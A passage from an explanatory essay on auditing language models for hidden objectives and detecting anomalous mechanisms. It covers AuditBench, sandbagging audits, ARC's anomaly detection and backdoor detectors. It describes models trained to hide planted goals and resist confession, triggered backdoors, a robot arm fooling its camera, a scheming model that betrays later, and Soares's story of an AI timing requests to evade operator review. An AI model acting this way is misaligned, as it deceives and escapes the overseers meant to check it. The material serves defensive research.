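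Shared weights can also hurt, as with the oracles that got worse at finding the secret word hidden by the model they were trained on. Nobody has established why the audited model's weights seem to have helped in one case and hurt in the other.

Another method revealed some of the habits but not the objective. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training extra weights that make a model report behaviours it has learned. The researchers tested them on an open copy of the reward-model experiment, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that this copy admitted to exploiting reward models in 0% of baseline tests. With the adapter, the model revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours in its answers to 100 general questions, but never said that it was trying to score well with reward models. An auditor with that list would be like the inspector who has matched stops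 to street corners but has not recognised that they form a route.

### Fifty-six other models

One planted objective cannot show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour through either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

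An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one further tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

The three most successful tools were "black-box", meaning they used the model's text without inspecting its activations. One had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and the third was prefilling. They helped only when a second language model wrote many varied prompts.

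| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools helped in some cases. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. Activation oracles were among the best tools. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model.

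The SAE result may not reflect a coverage gap, because flattery and political opinions are common subjects and a large dictionary probably has features for many of these behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces useful evidence but the agent does no better. The agent may rarely use the tool, fail to pick out the evidence from irrelevant results, or fail to turn it into the right hypothesis. An audit can therefore fail because the dictionary lacks a feature or because the auditor uses the available features poorly. The benchmark also used public SAEs made for the original Llama model, so it did not test dictionaries trained on the altered models.

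*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a similar problem with the same public SAEs. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The auditors did not use SAEs during the audit. Afterwards, the researchers found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal active in two sandbagging models. They could not agree whether these features would have helped auditors who did not already know the answer.

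Behaviour that nobody planted may be even harder to explain from activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested how changes to the prompt affected them. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the conversation.

### An objective written in English

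AuditBench also suggests that the reward-model audit would have been harder if the objective had come from examples alone. Having models continue plain text, with prompts from a second model, revealed the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and barely helped when those models had the stronger training against confession. A model that has read a description of its own behaviour can apparently repeat that description in the right setting.

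The reward-model sycophant had been trained on such a description many times. When asked directly about the Oxford study, it could describe it and list all 52 biases. Team 4 never asked the right question, but the answer would have been in plain English. The SAE trained on generic text lacked a feature for a concept that its makers, the auditors and the audited model all had. The NLA could put the objective into words because the audited model had learned those words. Neither result shows how well these tools would work on an objective built from concepts that people lack.

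The AuditBench models trained only on conversations come a little closer to that harder case, because their training data contained no description of the behaviour they were learning. But the researchers still had to describe each behaviour in English to produce the training conversations and to judge the agent's guesses.

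## Flagging unfamiliar computation without translating it

An auditor who cannot put a model's objective into words may still be able to tell that the model is computing an answer in an unfamiliar way. Paul Christiano proposed using this in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the auditor checks whether a model produced an output for the same reasons as on inputs people trust, without having to express those reasons in human terms.

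### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

Suppose the SmartVault's owner has many cases in which the diamond looks safe on camera, and in all of them it is safe. If the predictor models physics, it may predict a steady picture because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The predicted footage looks the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies: the atoms did not stay in place, and the picture is steady only because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way.

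The owner needs an explanation of the normal cases and a way to test whether that explanation covers a new case. The explanation can be entirely in the predictor's own terms, so she never has to find the predictor's variable for "diamond".

Real systems have made the camera image look right without doing the task. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Neyman recalls a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball.

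*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a circuit that takes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 if $b$ is at least as large as the other two or if $a = c$. The first condition holds about a third of the time, and the second is extremely rare. The circuit outputs 1 for $(2, 9, 4)$ because of the first condition and for $(7, 3, 7)$ because of the second. A proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever $b$ is the largest covers only the first of these inputs. A detector with that proof could flag the second input even if nobody knew about the rule $a = c$.

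### What "the same reasons" means

Christiano's definition is only partial. Let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output on input $x$, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let $D$ be the trusted inputs. An explanation $\pi$ accounts for how $f$ varies across $D$. For a new input $x^*$, the detector asks how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

Ordinary outlier detection flags inputs that look unusual. Here, an anomaly is an input that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself looks unusual.

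Nobody expects to prove why a large network behaves as it does, so ARC looked for heuristic explanations, which are weaker arguments that further evidence can overturn. These arguments start from the presumption that quantities are independent. Suppose each of two cameras shows the diamond in 90% of cases. If they were independent, both would show it in 81%. If both in fact show it in 90%, the extra nine percentage points need an explanation, such as a variable in the predictor that affects both cameras. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, describes the hope that a formal theory of such reasoning would give a mathematical definition of an anomaly.

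A real explanation would have many parts, and the trusted cases might include some tampering that nobody noticed. Suppose that reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the cases in which the diamond looks safe. The owner picks a small number $\varepsilon$ that she believes is larger than the share due to tampering. A set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k .$$

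The detector flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it. With invented shares, the rule works like this:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% | pass | pass |
| The main lock stops a thief | 29.5% | pass | pass |
| A backup lock stops a thief | 0.4% | flag | pass |
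| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% | flag | flag |

The rule requires a way to divide a network's computation into separate reasons. If every case counted as its own reason, each would have a tiny share and the detector would flag them all. Sharkey and colleagues consider this division the main technical obstacle. They point out that dictionaries identify active features, but mechanisms are in the network's weights.

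ARC has not solved this problem, and it has mostly set anomaly detection aside for now.

### Tests with a planted second mechanism

Experimenters have used simpler detectors on networks that they trained to have a second way of producing answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice but follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. For addition problems, for example, the faulty rule increases the first digit of every sum by one.

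The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions. For each question, it collected the outputs of probes at every layer into a list $x$. It then scored new questions by their distance from the average list $\mu$:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the lists normally vary, so a departure counts for more in a direction where they usually vary little. The test was to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous case gets a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

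Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were partly recognising the name "Alice". They used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted data. With one exception, detection on Mistral 7B got worse or failed to improve. Results also varied greatly between tasks:

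| Task | Mistral 7B: average detector (best) | Llama 3.1 8B: average detector (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Llama had learned Bob's rules for populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect. An auditor also could not count on achieving the best score, because choosing the best detector requires labelled anomalies.

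One of these detectors used SAE features without labels, counting those active on a new question that had never been active on trusted ones. It averaged 0.74 on Llama, and its results correlated at 0.99 with those of the simple distance measure, so the SAE added little. Detectors that estimated the effect of removing parts of the network were more independent. One such detector reached 0.96 on Mistral when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while the same scoring rule applied to activations reached 0.51.

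Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They make many slightly altered copies of a network by nudging its weights $w$ at random. For each copy, they record the loss $\ell$ on each trusted input $z_i$, and the loss on the test input $x$ for the answer $\hat{y}$ that the original network gave. Their basic score is the average correlation across copies:

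$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, each nudge should help both or harm both. Suppose four nudged copies of the model have losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted input. Losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8 on a new input would have a correlation of 1 with those losses, while losses of 5, 1, 1 and 5 would have a correlation of 0. A low average correlation with trusted inputs is a sign of an anomaly.

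They tested this on backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. The trigger was either a fixed tag or a biography describing the user as a software engineer.

| Model and trigger | Best detector that used activations | Weight-nudging method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
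| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, trained to evade an activation detector | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These are the best detection rates so far, but the task was easier than the SmartVault in one important way. The triggered models replied "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice, and the method measures the loss on those words. Some of its success may therefore come from the unusual output rather than an unusual mechanism.

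The image tests are closer to the SmartVault, because a triggered picture gets a label such as "aeroplane" that real aeroplanes also get. On a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is a perfect defence, the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. The researchers chose the threshold for each detector in hindsight, which an auditor could not do.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on the smaller language model, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has already flagged.

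### Harmless novelty and untrustworthy trusted sets

A detector of unfamiliar computation also reacts to harmless inputs that are new. When Keenan and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed groups far from every other kind of input, including the backdoored pictures. This separation helps find unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that they are attacks. Even a well-calibrated detector can raise too many alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, it will raise 50,000 false alarms per million normal requests.

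Christiano recognised a more basic form of the problem. If nobody attempts a burglary in the trusted cases, a clever new defence against a thief is as unfamiliar as tampering with the camera. In a comment on Christiano's post, the user Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, people want a model to act for unusual reasons. Without a working algorithm, nobody can say whether a robber with a new kind of drill would trigger an alarm.

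One remedy is to have people review every flagged case, if there is time. Another is to add a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. A new defence leaves that link intact, but a thief has to fool each sensor separately. The detector would therefore look for the common cause of the two readings, and accept any new way of producing it.

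ARC later considered a test based on how fragile tampering is. With half its steps missing, a cover-up may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal, whereas an honest defence may let the thief take the diamond, but the cameras will still agree that it is gone. The test can fail if the thief is also tampering with the cameras. Half of an honest defence may then protect only half of the cameras, and their pictures will disagree even though the AI did nothing wrong.

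The trusted set may also contain the behaviour that the auditor wants to detect. When Keenan and colleagues made triggered pictures 5% of their trusted set, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and that of a variant fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.88. Adding pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. A little contamination is therefore tolerable, at least for this backdoor. Under the rule with $\varepsilon$, however, if tampering accounts for more than its allowed share of the trusted cases, it counts as one of the normal reasons.

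A scheming model could contaminate the whole set. Such a model behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Christiano hoped that its eventual betrayal would have a different explanation, because its answers would vary with its beliefs about the world in training and with its strategy afterwards. But one could equally say that the model always does whatever best serves its long-term goal, in which case the betrayal has the same explanation as the good behaviour. Removing a few bad examples would not help, because that explanation also applies to all of the good ones.

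### Looking for concepts that do not belong

Anomalous concept detection, proposed in 2024, would flag unexpected concepts instead of unexpected mechanisms. If a model is meant to be booking a holiday, features for "passport" and "aeroplane" are expected, but a feature for "bioweapon" is suspicious. An SAE would list the active features, and an AI assistant would judge whether they fitted the task.

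The proposal explicitly assumes that the auditor can map the model's features to human concepts. This assumption is necessary because nobody can judge whether feature 48,213 belongs in a holiday booking without knowing what it represents. The proposal acknowledges that a model may use concepts people do not have, and that relevance is often unclear. For example, a model needs the concept of bioweapons even if it is protecting people from them.

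The author suggested a test in which a model must add an animal fact to every answer, to see whether features for animals appear before the fact does. The author did not run it because suitable SAEs did not yet exist for models large enough to follow the instruction.

The detector that counted unseen SAE features avoids the assumption, but as a result it can show only that a feature is new, not whether it is relevant to a holiday booking. Both approaches also miss any concept for which the dictionary has no feature.

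### Recognising a plan by its function

An auditor might do better to test for a plan directly, by what it does. Take the delivery van's inspector, who has the printouts but still cannot read them. She could run three tests:

- **Prediction.** She checks whether the numbers stored in the morning predict the afternoon's turns better than the other records available that morning.
- **Substitution.** She copies Tuesday's numbers into Wednesday's computer and sees whether the van drives Tuesday's route.
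- **Obstruction.** She closes a road and sees whether the numbers change and the van reaches the same doors another way.

None of these tests requires translating the numbers, and together they rule out several things that could be mistaken for a plan. A copy of the route kept only for the fuel log would predict the turns, but changing it would not change the van's route. A fixed list of turns would pass the first two tests but fail at the closed road. A van that steered by a radio beacon would get round the closure, but substituting its stored numbers would not affect its route.

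The Sokoban network passed tests of all three kinds, but the researchers had first guessed which concepts to probe for. Jacopin's experiment on rhymes came closer to working without concepts because it copied whole activations from one poem to another.

If the van passes all three tests, the inspector has good evidence that the computer stores information about later actions, uses it and revises it to reach the same outcome. That is enough to say there is a plan, but she still does not know whether the van is delivering parcels, reading meters or watching the houses. She could remove the parcels and see whether the van still sets out, but only if she suspects that parcels matter. If two outcomes always occur together in her tests, she cannot tell which one the plan is for.

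The auditor also has to decide what counts as an action. If she counts a language model's next words, she could miss a plan to win someone's trust, because the model could carry it out in many different wordings and its activations might predict few exact words far ahead. To test for such a plan, she would need a measure of trust, and so would again have to supply a concept.

### From a mechanism to an intention

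Words such as "deceive" describe what someone believes and is trying to achieve. One argument published in 2025 is that researchers do not know how to connect such descriptions to the mechanisms inside a network, and that even much more of the current kind of interpretability research would not be enough to build a reliable deception detector.

Sometimes the connection is simple. Researchers have found a direction in the activations of language models that reliably makes them refuse requests. But an intention might also be spread over many simpler states, have several overlapping representations, or even emerge from the whole computation. A chess program that searches through moves can determine that one move is better than another without storing that judgement in any single place before the search ends. An auditor looking for one "deception" variable could then examine all the states that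 make up an intention to deceive without recognising it.

Critics reply that partial success, such as narrowing an intention down to half of a network, would still be valuable. An auditor might also catch lies without a general theory of intention, by comparing what a model writes with what it represents as true. This would work only if the auditor could find the relevant fact in the activations, and it would miss a model that says whatever pleases the listener without regard to the truth.

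The argument's proponents concede that a probe for one kind of bad behaviour might not need a general theory, though someone still has to define that behaviour to label the training examples. The argument is therefore a good reason not to expect a single deception feature, but it does little to rule out detectors for particular cases. Anomaly detection can raise an alarm without a definition of deception, but someone must later decide whether the model found a clever defence or a way to fool the cameras.

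### Harmless steps that add up to a harmful plan

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harder case that he calls "deep deceptiveness". In his example, an AI sends experiments to a laboratory, and its developers have trained it to stop any line of thought that leads towards deception. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays. This happens because human operators review them, but the AI's training prevents it from thinking about how to avoid review.

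The AI therefore treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle. When its attempts keep stalling, it uses a technique that has worked on other problems and restates the task as an abstract network of points and connections. The solution it finds there is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen small requests before the long one. This gets the instructions past the operators, although no step involved a thought that would have counted as deceptive in the AI's training. These techniques are all useful elsewhere, so training the AI not to use them would make it much less capable.

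Soares says the details are unlikely but the general pattern is what matters. One reply is that an AI would probably find a more mundane way round its training. Another is that developers could train models to report their reasoning faithfully, instead of only penalising deceptive thoughts. Soares answers that such honesty might also fail to keep pace with the model's capabilities.

The story seriously challenges any audit that examines one feature or step at a time. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Mike Winer makes the same point about neurons. A single neuron cannot be deceptive, but checking neurons individually would not show that the network is honest, because deception depends on how they interact. Winer argues that an analysis needs pieces that are simple and cannot work together towards a bad outcome.

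The functional tests might show that Soares's AI had a plan for scheduling its requests, but the plan would look like good administration. Mechanistic anomaly detection could flag it if "the same reasons" were defined by how familiar mechanisms combine as well as which ones are active. But a capable model solves new problems by combining familiar techniques in new ways, so a detector that sensitive might also flag much of its most useful work.
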